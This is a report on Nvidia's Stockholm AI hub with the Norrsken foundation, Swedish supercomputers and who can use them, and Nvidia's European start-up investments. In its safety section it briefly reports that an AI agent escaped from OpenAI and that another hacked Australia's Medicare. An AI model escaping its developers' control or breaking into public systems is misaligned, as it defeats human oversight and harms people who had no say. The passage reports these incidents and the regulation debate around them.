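# The Stockholm AI hub of Nvidia and a Klarna co-founder's foundation

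## The two partners and how they came to AI start-ups, 2016 to 2026

Euronews reported on 15 October 2026 that Nvidia, the American company whose chips run much of the world's artificial intelligence, had partnered with a Klarna co-founder's foundation to launch an AI hub in Stockholm (*Nvidia to open Stockholm AI hub for start-ups*, 2026). The hub is to house Nvidia staff and selected Swedish start-ups working on health and climate, next to a biotechnology demonstration lab.

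A hub here means shared premises where start-ups work beside one another and beside staff of a partner company, in this case Nvidia. The foundation is almost certainly Norrsken (Swedish for "northern lights"), a Stockholm non-profit that Niklas Adalberth set up in 2016. This is an inference from the headline's wording, but a fairly safe one, because Adalberth is the one of Klarna's three founders who left to build a foundation for start-ups, and Norrsken has housed start-ups in a Stockholm building since 2017.

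### Adalberth and the money from Klarna

Klarna is a Swedish payments company that Adalberth founded in 2005 with Sebastian Siemiatkowski and Victor Jacobsson. It pays online shops at once, lets shoppers settle the bill later, and earns much of its income from fees it charges the shops. Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs promise part of their gains to good causes, lists Sequoia, Atomico and General Atlantic among Klarna's backers. The founders' shares became very valuable as investors like these bought in at higher prices. Adalberth put his gains into Norrsken after more than ten years as Klarna's deputy chief executive.

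Klarna listed its shares in New York in September 2025, far too late to pay for any of this. Bloomberg Tax's *Klarna CEO Unites $1 Billion Stake to Fuel Bets Outside Fintech* (2025) describes a deal days later that valued Siemiatkowski's holding company at $1.03 billion. The holding company owned 6.5% of Klarna, which would make Klarna worth roughly $16 billion. Adalberth had almost none of his Klarna stake left by then. Zonebourse's *Gustav Erik Niklas Adalberth*, an entry on a French site for investors, lists a holding of about 0.06%, worth some $4 million in May 2026. Such sites count only the holdings they can find, so the entry is poor evidence of his total wealth, but it suggests that he parted with most of his Klarna shares while the company was still private.

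Sources differ on how much Adalberth gave Norrsken. Wealth and Society's *Niklas Adalberth, Founder Norrsken Foundation* reports that he contributed $20 million at the launch in June 2016 and committed another $62 million in December 2017, which makes $82 million. The World Economic Forum's undated profile, *Niklas Adalberth*, reports that he donated $125 million "to found" the foundation.

The smaller figures, $20 million and $62 million, together give a sound account of what Adalberth had put in or promised by the end of 2017. The exchange rate was about 8.4 kronor to the dollar on both dates, so they come to roughly 170 million and 520 million kronor. The reference entry *Niklas Adalberth* cites a headline of 12 December 2017, by the journalist Mimi Billing, about the Klarna founder putting half a billion kronor into Norrsken.

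The $125 million is probably a running total from some years after the founding, including further gifts or perhaps his own money in Norrsken's investment funds. This is a guess, because the profile gives no breakdown. The two figures cannot be the same money converted at different rates, because that would take a dollar worth about 5.5 kronor, far from any rate in those years. If the launch money was $20 million, the $125 million also cannot be what he paid at the founding. By either count he gave away a large part of his fortune, which Family Office Hub put at 1.9 billion kronor (about €180 million) in an article about one of Norrsken's funds. That article deserves only modest trust, because it wrongly calls him Klarna's former chief executive.

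### What Norrsken built with it

In its first years Norrsken's scope was broader than technology investment. The Religious Freedom & Business Foundation's *Niklas Adalberth*, a profile written for an award nomination, quotes an early self-description in which Norrsken stated "a strong belief in Effective Altruism", the movement that tries to direct money to where the evidence suggests it will do the most good. Norrsken would back companies or charities, whichever looked likelier to help. One of its early projects was the Welcome App, which helped newly arrived immigrants meet people and find their way around Swedish society.

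In 2017 Norrsken converted a former tram depot in Stockholm into Norrsken House, 2,400 square metres of shared offices, and by the end of that year 112 companies had moved in, according to Wealth and Society. Founders Pledge counted over 350 members soon afterwards. That is about three people per company and seven square metres per person, which suggests that the tenants were very young firms, most of them too small to want their own office. Members pay for their places, but Family Office Hub reports that Norrsken halved the price for "impact" start-ups, companies that aim at a social or environmental gain as well as a profit.

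The Stockholm house filled quickly and then stayed about the same size. When the World Economic Forum wrote its profile, Norrsken had about 125 companies there and was opening a second house in Kigali, Rwanda. The profile calls the Kigali house Africa's largest hub for entrepreneurs. Norrsken also calls its houses hubs, but they are shared offices with a common purpose and are not usually described as including staff from a partner company. A house in Barcelona followed. By 2024 the network had three houses and more than 2,500 members, according to Brilliant Minds' *Niklas Adalberth* (2024), a speaker's biography from a Stockholm conference.

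Norrsken's investment funds are separate from its houses and are now much larger than Adalberth's gifts. The foundation started with a small seed fund, which invested in companies at the very beginning. In December 2019 it launched a €100 million fund to invest in start-ups from the seed stage to Series A, their first large round of investment (Darrah, 2019, *Klarna cofounder Niklas Adalberth’s Norrsken Foundation launches €100m impact fund*). Adalberth said it would be the biggest fund of its kind in Europe once it closed. Much of the money came from others. Investors in Norrsken VC, the foundation's venture capital firm, have included Saminvest, owned by the Swedish state, and Ramsbury Invest, owned by the Persson family of the clothing chain H&M.

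Norrsken later listed five funds on its careers page: Norrsken VC, Norrsken22, Norrsken Accelerator, Norrsken Launcher and the Norrsken Africa Seed Fund. It said they had raised more than $500 million. Brilliant Minds reported more than $750 million under management in 2024, and Norrsken has more recently given figures of nearly $1 billion and over 100 companies. Money raised is what investors put in, while money under management can also include increases in the value of what the funds already own, so the difference need not all be new money. The money belongs to investors who want it back with a return, so the foundation could not simply spend it on a hub as it could an endowment.

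The funds also make their own decisions. Molten Ventures, a London investment company, describes Norrsken VC as a firm that grew out of the foundation and shares its mission but operates independently. A place in a foundation-run building therefore does not guarantee an investment from Norrsken VC.

The foundation's other route to young companies is its accelerator. An accelerator trains and advises a group of start-ups for a fixed period, often in return for shares in them. Norrsken counts its accelerator among its five funds, so it presumably also invests money in the companies in return for shares. Norrsken calls it the world's leading accelerator for early-stage impact start-ups but offers no ranking to support this.

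A hub can operate without any of that. Invest in Gothenburg, the city's investment agency, describes AI Gothenburg, a Swedish hub that already has Nvidia among its technology partners, as neither an incubator nor an accelerator. It takes no shares and chooses its own companies, and "the environment itself is the programme." It also bargains with suppliers on its members' behalf for cheaper computing power and AI tools. Whether the Stockholm hub will follow the same pattern or borrow from Norrsken's accelerator depends on its terms, which can't be inferred from either partner's history.

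### The turn to AI

Norrsken came to AI partly through the companies it had backed. In May 2025 it congratulated Algoma, a graduate of its accelerator, on raising $2.3 million. Algoma sells property developers software that gathers planning rules, market data, a rough building design and a financial forecast in minutes. Its founders present it as AI-native, meaning built around AI from the start. The argument for calling this impact investing is that faster paperwork leads to more and better housing. Like much impact investing, it supports an ordinary business tool with a plausible but indirect social benefit.

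Norrsken then made AI a cause in its own right. In an undated appeal to what it calls "problem engineers", Norrsken compares AI to the Industrial Revolution and asks founders to use it on problems in climate, health and food. "Let's not waste it on another sales agent," Norrsken writes. The main activity of the campaign, called Prompt What Matters, is the Fixathon, a 24-hour sprint in which teams build an AI tool for a real-world problem. Norrsken says hundreds of people have taken part so far. Teams can build a demonstration in a day, but seldom much more. To turn it into a company, they need an office, customers, computing capacity and people who know the tools, and a hub could plausibly supply some of these.

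Why the foundation moved this way is less clear. Climate and health were always on its list. Market pressure may also have played a part. In the summer of 2025, Norrsken's events page carried a Swedish headline from the trade outlet Impact Loop about investors and founders leaving the impact sector for something bigger because it was "not radical enough". One headline is weak evidence about a whole sector, but Norrsken depends on attracting ambitious founders, and it had good reason to follow them as they moved into AI in 2025.

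### What Nvidia sells

Nvidia came to AI start-ups as a supplier. Its central product is the graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip developers use to train and run most AI models. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images, which requires doing the same simple arithmetic for millions of points at once. Neural networks require similar work, mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers, and a chip that does thousands of multiplications at the same time finishes far sooner than one that does them one by one.

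Few large customers now buy the chips individually. Nvidia's marketplace offers data centre equipment, networking, complete systems, software, workstations and robotics hardware. One of the biggest items is the GB300 NVL72, a cabinet that connects 72 GPUs so they can work on one task. Dagens PS's *Miljarddator i bruk* (2026) describes Sferical One, a Swedish supercomputer that a group of large companies built from 16 of these cabinets. It has 1,152 GPUs and cost an estimated total of more than a billion kronor, or roughly 870,000 kronor per GPU, including its share of everything else in the system.

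Small start-ups rent compute, the computing capacity for training and running AI models, rather than buying the hardware. They usually rent it by the hour from a cloud provider. For many young AI firms, compute is one of the largest expenses after salaries, so cheaper compute is the most obvious thing a chipmaker can offer them.

Nvidia's hold on developers rests on software as much as on chips. In 2007 it released CUDA, a software layer for programming its GPUs. A programmer writes a small function, and CUDA runs thousands of copies of it in parallel on the chip, each on its own piece of the data. Nvidia has since added libraries of ready-made functions for neural networks, molecular simulation, weather models and much else, so most people who use CUDA never write such a function themselves. They work in a general AI toolkit like PyTorch, which calls the libraries.

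CUDA programs run on Nvidia's GPUs. Rival chipmakers have their own software layers, and a company whose code stays entirely within PyTorch can often switch to them easily. A company that has tuned its own functions for CUDA, or depends on a specialised Nvidia library, must rewrite and retest that part of its product. Such libraries are important in biology and climate modelling, the fields the hub has chosen. Nvidia therefore gains most by reaching companies before they have settled on their tools, which is enough to explain why it would court firms that for now buy hardly anything. Jensen Huang, its founder and chief executive, has been open about seeing a market in start-ups. Weberg, in *NVIDIA CEO Ignites AI Conversation in Stockholm*, quotes him as saying on an earlier visit to the city that generative AI was creating "a whole slew of new startups".

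### Inception, the offer open to start-ups anywhere

Nvidia has courted AI start-ups since 2016 through a programme called Inception. A Swedish start-up can already join without moving offices, so any benefit of the Stockholm hub has to be measured against what Inception offers. Nvidia's *For Startups Building What’s Next in AI* sets out the terms as they stood in late November 2026. Membership is free and Nvidia takes no equity. There are no deadlines or cohorts, and a company needs no funding or revenue to apply. It must be registered, be less than ten years old, and have at least one developer and a working website.

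Nvidia bars consultancies, contract developers, cryptocurrency companies, cloud providers, resellers, distributors and publicly listed companies from joining. It doesn't explain why. It may exclude cloud providers and resellers because they are the firms best placed to buy chips at a discount meant for start-ups and pass them on to someone else.

The discount is limited. Members buy GPUs from suppliers rather than from Nvidia, which does not control the suppliers' prices. Nvidia's "preferred pricing" is a rebate off the supplier's standard price. It covers only some of the GPUs made for business use, and Nvidia can change which ones. When GPUs are scarce, Nvidia will give members contact details for suppliers that may have some, but it guarantees nothing more. The rebate helps companies that buy hardware, while the free cloud credits from Nvidia and its partners are more useful to companies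 that rent it.

Nvidia promises those credits in its public terms but doesn't say how much they are worth. Thunder Compute, a company that rents out GPUs and advertises itself as a cheap addition to Inception, writes of up to $100,000 in credits with Amazon's cloud business and up to another $100,000 for Nvidia's own cloud service. Thunder Compute's figures are best read as maximums that some members may reach.

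The rest of the package is training and introductions to investors. Members get codes for free self-paced courses and discounts on workshops with a teacher. They can also apply for Inception Capital Connect, which introduces start-ups to venture capital firms in Nvidia's network. This part of the programme is selective. Nvidia asks for a pitch deck and uses a company's funding history to judge which members to introduce, so a firm can be a full member for years without meeting an investor through the programme.

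Size has a lot to do with that. Nvidia (2019) counted over 5,000 members in September 2019. Lemonde, in *NVIDIA Inception Introduces New and Updated Benefits for Startup Members*, later announced that the programme had passed 10,000, and Thunder Compute now puts it above 40,000. Nvidia cannot give each of 40,000 companies an engineer to talk to. Even at 5,000, it reserved dedicated relationship managers for a chosen group called Inception Premier, and everyone else dealt mostly with a website, as members still do. Thunder Compute calls Inception a "virtual accelerator", but unlike a typical accelerator it has no fixed length and no group that starts and finishes together. Members in Stockholm get little regular time with someone from Nvidia who understands their particular problem, and sharing a building with Nvidia staff might provide that.

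Inception does not invest in start-ups, so they can belong to it without selling Nvidia a share. Nvidia's venture capital arm, NVentures, buys equity stakes in start-ups alongside other investors, and the parent company has also bought stakes in several European AI companies directly.

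## Nvidia's computers and partnerships in Sweden, 2023 to October 2026

Before the hub, Nvidia worked in Sweden mostly on large shared computers, and the Wallenberg family was involved in most of that work. The Wallenbergs have been industrialists since the nineteenth century and hold stakes in several of Sweden's biggest companies. *Nvidia and Wallenberg businesses starting AI venture in Sweden* (Daly, 2025) reports that the family's foundations give more than 2.9 billion kronor a year to research and education. When the owners of Sferical One, the most expensive of the computers, launched it in October 2026, they had not announced any way for start-ups to use it. A less publicised EU programme already offered start-ups free computing time.

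### Berzelius and Huang's first visit

The Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation paid for Berzelius, a supercomputer at Linköping University, some 200 kilometres south-west of Stockholm. An upgrade finished around January 2023 brought it to 94 Nvidia DGX A100 systems with eight GPUs each, or 752 GPUs in total. Weberg put its speed at nearly half an exaflop (half a billion billion operations a second) in the low-precision arithmetic that AI models use.

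Huang came to Stockholm to mark the upgrade and talked on stage with Marcus Wallenberg before more than 600 people. He said the two of them had started discussing such a computer years earlier. By then, researchers had used Berzelius to train the first Swedish large language model, an AI model that learns to write from huge amounts of text. But Berzelius was an academic machine and of little direct use to companies.

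### The companies' plan of May 2025

On 24 May 2025 five businesses announced that they would build their own computer with Nvidia: the drug maker AstraZeneca, the telecoms supplier Ericsson, the defence company Saab, the bank SEB and the family holding company Wallenberg Investments. Evertiq's *Swedish giants to build AI factory with Nvidia* describes a plan for two DGX SuperPODs, which are ready-made clusters of Nvidia cabinets, and a jointly owned company to run them. Nvidia also promised its first AI Technology Center in Sweden, for joint research and training.

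Huang said that Sweden was "building its first AI infrastructure". This is hard to reconcile with his praise of Berzelius in 2023 as a fundamental instrument of future science. The change in 2025 was that large companies were buying compute together for their own products.

They called the project sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country or its companies can run on infrastructure and data under their own control. This matters in practice to a bank with customer records or a company that designs fighter aircraft, because each has data it can't send to a foreign cloud provider. The control is limited, though, because the chips and much of the software come from one American supplier, and a machine in Sweden still depends on that supplier for updates, repairs and eventual replacement.

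### Swedish language models

Eighteen days later Nvidia made a smaller agreement with two public institutions, NAISS and the National Library of Sweden, to develop advanced models for Swedish. NAISS is the national body that provides supercomputing to Swedish researchers. It serves more than 8,600 users at some 30 universities and institutes, according to Linköping University's *National Academic Infrastructure for Supercomputing in Sweden (NAISS)*. The library's research group, KBLab, develops language models.

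According to NAISS (2025), NAISS would provide the computing for training and running the models, and Nvidia would provide software and technical expertise. The Swedish side also brought the researchers and the library's expertise. Nvidia's contribution was cheaper but still useful, since few people know how to train a large model efficiently across hundreds of GPUs.

In February 2026 the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation's *New Initiative Aims to Give Sweden Its Own Large-Scale AI Language Model* (2026) announced a national project with researchers from eight universities. Authors, publishers and news organisations are to contribute edited text for training. WASP, an AI research programme that the foundation funds, will pay up to 30 million kronor, and its total contribution may reach 40 million. The project will use Berzelius. It is unclear whether the project continues the work agreed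 with Nvidia. Erik Lindahl, the director of NAISS, had hoped in 2025 for a broader collaboration between WASP and Nvidia, but the announcement does not mention Nvidia.

Forty million kronor is a small budget for this kind of work, enough to buy 46 GPUs at Sferical One's cost per GPU. The project is feasible because Berzelius already exists.

### Arrhenius and the AI factory

Sweden's newest public supercomputer is Arrhenius, also in Linköping, which NAISS put into production in June 2026. EuroHPC JU, the body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together, inaugurated it with NAISS on 8 September. EuroHPC JU (2026) gives the value of Arrhenius as €68.5 million and its speed as more than 60 petaflops (60 million billion operations a second), which ranked it 42nd in the world in June.

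Arrhenius has 382 GPU nodes with four Nvidia GPUs each, 1,528 in all. At about 11 kronor to the euro, the system cost a little under half a million kronor per GPU, including its ordinary processors and storage.

It also makes Swedish academic computing more dependent on Nvidia. Dardel, an older national machine in Stockholm, has many GPUs from Nvidia's rival AMD, and NAISS warns its users that they must convert software written for CUDA. NAISS will switch Dardel off on 1 January 2027 and move its projects to Arrhenius. After that, Swedish research groups that apply for national GPU time will in practice be applying to use Nvidia's chips, and they will have less reason to keep their code portable. This dependence results from a public purchase rather than from a partnership or the hub.

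Arrhenius is a general-purpose computer for science. The public service aimed at start-ups is the Sweden AI Factory, which opened in April 2025 under the name Mimer. The EU uses the term "AI factory" for a support centre that combines computing time with expert help, and EuroHPC JU now oversees 19. NAISS runs the Swedish one with RISE, Sweden's state-owned research institute. According to NAISS's *Sweden wins AI Factories bid*, EuroHPC JU and Sweden each pay half the cost and allocate half the computing time.

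The factory did not yet have its own supercomputer when Nvidia and the foundation announced the hub. In April 2026 EuroHPC JU signed a contract with the computer maker Bull for a machine in Linköping. EuroHPC JU (2026) put the budget at €29.76 million, including maintenance, and said the machine would primarily serve start-ups and other small firms. It should come online in 2027. Until then the factory helps its clients get time on existing EuroHPC systems.

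RISE's *Sweden's AI Factory Powers Up* (2025) promised start-ups and small and medium-sized companies free use of the factory, while large companies, public bodies and researchers would pay the cost. By October 2026 RISE was describing access as free for universities and the public sector too. *The Mimer AI Innovation Factory* (Wikfeldt, 2025) gives more exact terms. Access is free for "selected excellent projects", and small companies receive it under the EU's *de minimis* rules. These rules let a government give a company small amounts of aid, generally up to €300,000 over three years, without the European Commission's approval. The value of the computing time counts towards that ceiling, along with any other such aid the company has had. At an illustrative €3 per GPU-hour (one GPU running for one hour), the ceiling would come to 100,000 GPU-hours, enough to run 11 GPUs for a year. That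 is plenty for adapting an existing model but far too little for training a leading one from scratch.

The factory's support may matter more than the computing hours it provides. Thor Wikfeldt, its co-director at RISE, says this support ranges from a helpdesk for experienced users to experts who join a company's project team from the first plan to the finished system. The factory also has premises in Stockholm and Linköping for workshops and meet-ups. EuroHPC JU counted more than 230 clients by October 2026. The factory had reported more than 200 companies in April, so growth seems to have slowed, although "clients" and "companies" may not be the same count.

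Wikfeldt said on the AIAW Podcast that companies can use the public supercomputers for research and development but not for everyday operations. A start-up can train its model on them but has to rent computers elsewhere to serve customers.

Nvidia joined this programme on 15 October 2026, the day it joined the hub. Evertiq's *Nvidia ska hjälpa svenska småföretag att utveckla AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia will contribute expertise, training and help reaching the market to an accelerator it runs jointly with the factory. The fields include life science, materials, autonomous systems and games. RISE has not disclosed how many companies will take part, when the programme starts, or whether Nvidia will contribute anything besides expertise. Less than two weeks later, Germany's JUPITER AI Factory announced a similar collaboration with Nvidia to support start-ups and small firms, according to idw's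 *JUPITER AI Factory Collaborates with NVIDIA to Support Startups and SMEs* (2026).

### Sferical One, from plan to launch

In August 2025 the companies behind the May 2025 plan launched Sferical AI, a jointly owned company in Linköping with Jenny Nordlöw as chief executive. Sferical AI installed two SuperPODs with 1,152 GPUs, matching the specification that was public by September 2025 (Datacenter Forum, 2025). The machine started work in late summer 2026, about 15 months after the plan. The formal launch followed on 15 October in a Stockholm concert hall, with Huang present. It was his third visit to Sweden in four years, after visits in 2023 and 2025. During the 2025 visit, Linköping University made him an honorary doctor.

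At a cost of at least 870,000 kronor per GPU, the purchase alone would come to about 20 kronor per GPU-hour if the owners kept every GPU busy for five years, and about 40 at half that use. Sharing makes sense because five companies whose demand peaks at different times can keep a machine busier than one company can.

Sferical AI has not published the machine's speed. ServerNews' *В Швеции появился суперкомпьютер Sferical One на базе NVIDIA DGX GB300* (2026) used the specifications of a single cabinet to calculate the machine's theoretical speed as about 11.5 exaflops with 8-bit numbers, but only 1.6 petaflops with 64-bit numbers. The number of bits determines how precisely the computer stores each value. AI models tolerate very rough values, while most conventional simulations of weather, climate or fluids need 64 bits.

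The 8-bit figure is over 20 times the one Nvidia gave for Berzelius, but the Berzelius figure is for 16-bit numbers, and comparing them at the same precision would roughly halve the gap. In 64-bit work, Arrhenius reaches 60 petaflops, which makes it more than 35 times as fast as Sferical One, and it probably cost less. A climate start-up that runs physical simulations would therefore want Arrhenius, while one that trains neural networks on the results would prefer Sferical One if it could get access.

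### Who may use it

The owners have fairly consistently said that the computing power is for partner companies. When they launched Sferical AI, Ericsson (2025) said it would supply computing power to "participating partners". Sferical AI's website, *Sovereign AI compute for the next industrial chapter* (2026), offers capacity to "our partner companies". The research covers drug discovery at AstraZeneca, AI models for telecoms networks at Ericsson, defence uses at Saab and financial services at SEB.

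The only outsider to gain access so far is the bearing maker SKF, which joined as a "strategic partner" in 2026. Sferical AI did not disclose what SKF pays or whether it holds shares. SKF had sales of almost 92 billion kronor in 2025, so its entry is very little evidence of whether a start-up with ten employees could also gain access.

Nvidia describes the users more broadly. In its account of the launch, in DIGITIMES's *NVIDIA CEO and Sweden's Technology Leaders Discuss Compute's Next Chapter* (2026), Nvidia says the machine "will allow researchers in Sweden and the Nordics" to adapt and run Nemotron, its family of open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and adapt. Huang also spoke of mobilising researchers and entrepreneurs.

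The two descriptions can both be true if "researchers" means the partners' own, since AstraZeneca and Ericsson employ thousands of them. Evertiq's *Svenska industrijättar lanserar Sferical One, en gemensam AI-superdator* (2026) supports this reading. It reports that Sferical AI will develop services on top of Nemotron, which the companies can adapt to their own uses and security requirements. Or the owners may plan to admit universities later. Neither Nvidia nor Sferical AI has announced an application procedure, a price or a share of the machine's time for outsiders, so university groups can't yet apply. Sferical One is probably for its partners' use, and other researchers probably have to work with one of them to get access.

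When the partners launched Sferical AI, they said Nvidia's technology centre would eventually offer courses to Swedish industry more widely, according to defence-industry.eu's *Swedish industry companies launch Sferical AI to drive competitiveness in artificial intelligence*. Marcus Wallenberg had predicted "valuable spillover effects" from the start, and the courses would be a modest example. A bigger one would be engineers who learn to run large models at Ericsson and later leave to start companies, but that will take years to show.

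### Regulation and safety at the launch

Safety came up on 15 October because of recent incidents with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. One agent had escaped from OpenAI in what Dagens PS calls the Hugging Face incident, named after a site where developers share models. Another had hacked Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Several leaders of AI companies had issued warnings.

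Huang was not worried, saying that the methods for containing agents are well known and that no Swedish company should ever appear in a newspaper because of an agent incident. He said companies should not release models that are unsafe. He called himself a "responsible optimist" and told reporters that nobody can hope, dream or regulate their way to AI safety, because someone has to build the technology that makes AI safe.

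Ebba Busch, the deputy prime minister, worried more about losing the industry. "If we overregulate AI, it's not going to happen here," she told the audience. But she also said she wanted Sweden to lead in finding an "innovative regulatory framework". On LinkedIn the same day, she wrote about protecting people's security and keeping control of the technology, and about the nuclear power she thinks AI will need.

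Huang is right that a law cannot contain an agent by itself. But if the methods are as well known as he says, the incidents are harder to excuse, and people who want binding rules can cite the same fact. A developer in a race gains by releasing early, while outsiders like Medicare, who had no say in the release, suffer part of the damage. A rule can require every developer to use the known methods, so that careful developers aren't at a disadvantage. The EU's AI Act of 2024 follows similar reasoning by requiring developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Huang also has a commercial interest, since such rules would slow down his customers.

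Some of the Swedish researchers closest to these machines want more governance than Huang does. Two weeks before the launch, scientists at Linköping University called for more responsibility, better governance and attention to sustainability in AI development, which is milder than demanding new laws. In 2025, Petra Dalunde, co-director of the AI factory at RISE, acknowledged that the rules can feel daunting to a company and said the factory was there to help with compliance. If it does that well, Busch's worry applies less, at least to small firms.

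### What a start-up or a university group could use

In October 2026, then, access to the big machines in Sweden depended heavily on who was asking.

| Machine | Status | Small start-up | University group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berzelius | Running | No regular route | Academic AI research |
| Arrhenius | Running since June 2026 | Through EuroHPC JU's calls for applications | Free through NAISS |
| Other EuroHPC systems, with the AI factory's help | Running | Free for selected development projects | Free for selected projects |
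| The AI factory's own machine | Due in 2027 | Main intended user | Also eligible |
| Sferical One | Running since late summer 2026 | No announced route | No announced route, despite Nvidia's remark |

University groups had the clearest terms. The applicant must be at least an assistant professor, so a doctoral student or postdoc needs a senior colleague to apply for them. NAISS handles medium-sized requests every month, and a group that applied by 15 October could expect an answer before 1 November. It could get at most 5,000 GPU-hours a month on Arrhenius, enough to run about seven GPUs around the clock. Bigger projects compete in separate rounds. Sferical One can deliver about 840,000 GPU-hours a month to its five owners and SKF.

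A researcher who leaves the university to found a company loses academic access and has to apply as a business. According to CSC, the Finnish state's computing centre for science, EuroHPC's AI factories offer industry three kinds of access for different levels of need. All three are free to start-ups and other small AI companies "for innovation purposes". Other industrial users can pay for what they use.

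A five-person company in Stockholm that wanted to adapt an open model to predict how proteins fold could therefore have got computing time and an expert's help without Nvidia's hub and without giving up shares. It would have had to apply, be selected and stay under the state-aid ceiling. Once hospitals or drug companies used the product daily, the company would also have had to move to a commercial cloud provider, where credits from Nvidia's Inception programme could have paid some of the first bills.

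## Nvidia's investments in European AI companies, 2025 to October 2026

Nvidia has mostly supplied computers and expertise in Sweden, but elsewhere in Europe it has also bought shares in AI companies. In October 2026 Huang said Nvidia had invested nearly $10 billion in Europe in a year. Little is public about where that money went. Nvidia joined a funding round for one Swedish start-up, Lovable, in 2025, but none of the 13 companies named during Huang's October tour is Swedish.

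### The deals of 2025

Nvidia joined 14 funding rounds for European technology companies in 2025, up from seven in 2024, five in 2023 and one in 2022. *Nvidia Participates in 14 European Funding Rounds in 2025*, a short summary on a site for investors, attributes these counts to the data company Dealroom. *Jensen's Paris, London, Berlin tour is hoovering up useful startups... for Nvidia* (Butcher, 2026) also gives 14 rounds, double the year before. Europe accounted for about a sixth of the 86 rounds Nvidia joined worldwide.

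Companies usually announce the total raised in a funding round but not how much each investor put in, which makes Nvidia's spending easy to overstate. The largest European round Nvidia joined in 2025 raised €1.7 billion for Mistral AI, a French developer of open models, at a valuation of €11.7 billion. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, supplied €1.3 billion, so Nvidia and all the other investors together put in about €400 million. The investors' site wrongly describes the whole €1.7 billion as Nvidia's largest European commitment of the year.

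The same caution applies to the $600 million round for Quantinuum, a British-American maker of quantum computers, and to the $330 million round for Lovable, a Stockholm company whose software builds apps from plain-language descriptions. Lovable's round valued the company at $6.6 billion. If that valuation includes the new money, investors in the round bought about 5% of the company in total, and Nvidia must have bought less than that.

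Nscale, a British company that builds data centres for AI, is the clearest exception. In September 2025 Huang announced a £500 million investment in it, which appears to have been Nvidia's own money. Nscale raised $1.53 billion that year. If that total includes the £500 million, Nvidia supplied more than 40% of it. A company like Nscale spends much of what it raises on GPUs, so Nvidia was financing one of its own customers.

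On 18 September 2025 Nvidia also promised £2 billion for British AI start-ups (Nvidia, 2025). It named as partners the venture capital firms Accel, Air Street Capital, Balderton Capital, Hoxton Ventures and Phoenix Court. Nvidia argued that expensive energy, a shortage of supercomputing and a lack of venture capital outside London were holding British start-ups back. It set no deadline and did not say how much of the money would go to its own stakes and how much to its work with the funds. It said the investment would be "domiciled in the United States", which probably means that an American part of the company holds the shares.

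Bloomberg's *Nvidia to Invest in UK Firms Including Wayve, Revolut* (2025) lists seven companies that Huang planned to back: the self-driving technology developers Wayve and Oxa, the finance app Revolut, and the AI companies PolyAI, Synthesia, Latent Labs and Basecamp Research. Only Wayve had a stated amount, a planned $500 million, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia to invest £2BN in UK AI startups* (2025). That would be nearly a fifth of the £2 billion pledge, but the two reports don't make clear whether it counts towards the total. By October 2026 Nvidia's British portfolio included Wayve, Synthesia and Basecamp Research. Wayve is weak evidence that Nvidia was keeping its pledge, because Nvidia already owned shares in the company before making it.

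### October 2026, from Paris to Berlin

Huang began a tour of European capitals in Paris on 13 October 2026. He said Nvidia would announce $2 billion of new European investments within a week, on top of $8 billion in the past year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia plans $2 billion in new European AI investments*. He named four French companies: Doctolib, which runs a service for booking doctors' appointments and managing medical practices; Pigment, which sells business planning software; Genesis AI, which works on robots; and Entalpic, which uses AI to develop materials. He joked that he was "the biggest VC in Europe", according to *Nvidia's global power play* (Basu, 2026).

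The next day in London, Huang added five more companies: Boltz, Foresight, Hiverge, Prima Mente and Riverlane. Tech.eu's *Nvidia bets on five UK startups* (2026) describes these investments as planned, so Nvidia may not yet have paid for the shares. Nvidia called Boltz, which makes open models for drug discovery, a London company, but Butcher found that every funding database places it in Boston.

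Nvidia also promised British universities $250 million of compute over five years for research on the safety and security of AI agents. Recipients are to include groups at University College London, Oxford and Imperial College London. In *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research*, Dina (2026) adds that the universities would get access through Nvidia's cloud partners and that nobody had yet signed an agreement.

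This could be a valuable gift. At an illustrative $3 per GPU-hour, $50 million a year would keep about 1,900 GPUs running around the clock, more than Arrhenius has. University researchers rarely get that much compute for safety work, and the incidents discussed at the Sferical One launch show why such work is needed. But the gift's value depends on terms that aren't settled, especially whether researchers can publish findings that embarrass Nvidia or its customers. The $250 million is also the value placed on the computing time, which may cost Nvidia much less to provide.

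Huang was in Stockholm on 15 October, within the week he had set for investing the promised $2 billion. Dagens PS's *Nvidia planerar nya miljardsatsningar i Europa* (2026) had reported the promise and mentioned the visit, but named no Swedish recipient.

EconoTimes' *Huang Puts Nvidia's Germany Investment at Nearly $1 Billion* (2026) lists the German companies Agile Robots, Avelios Medical, Mirelo and Reflex Aerospace as potential recipients of Nvidia investment. At an investment summit in Berlin on 20 October, Huang said Nvidia had invested nearly $1 billion in Germany over the past year. He urged other investors to hurry, suggesting Nvidia might otherwise reach the promising companies first.

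The following day Huang opened Nvidia's developer conference in Berlin. *Nvidia-Chef Huang sieht großes Robotik-Potenzial in Europa* (trend, 2026) quotes him as saying that Nvidia had invested nearly $10 billion in the past year and announced stakes in 14 start-ups in the past week alone.

The $10 billion is almost certainly the earlier $8 billion plus the new $2 billion, so adding it to them would count the same money twice. Not all of it went to the 14 start-ups, although trend's own summary of the speech conflates the two figures. *Nvidia CEO encourages Europe's lagging AI sector and offers tools* (McHugh, 2026) reports that the $10 billion was for European "startups and partners", which can include large established companies. Nvidia's October 2025 agreement to buy $1 billion of shares in Nokia, the Finnish telecoms equipment maker, would fit that description.

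| Company | Country | Business | Announced | Sum disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | France | Open AI models | 2025 | €1.7 billion for the whole round |
| Nscale | UK | AI data centres | 2025 | £500 million, apparently from Nvidia |
| Wayve | UK | Self-driving technology | 2025 | $500 million planned by Nvidia |
| Quantinuum | UK and US | Quantum computers | 2025 | $600 million for the whole round |
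| Lovable | Sweden | Software that builds apps | 2025 | $330 million for the whole round |
| Doctolib | France | Digital health services | October 2026 | None |
| Entalpic | France | AI for new materials | October 2026 | None |
| Genesis AI | France | Robotics | October 2026 | None |
| Pigment | France | Business planning software | October 2026 | None |
| Boltz | UK or US | AI for drug discovery | October 2026 | None |
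| Foresight | UK | Software for construction projects | October 2026 | None |
| Hiverge | UK | AI that designs algorithms | October 2026 | None |
| Prima Mente | UK | AI for brain diseases | October 2026 | None |
| Riverlane | UK | Quantum error correction | October 2026 | None |
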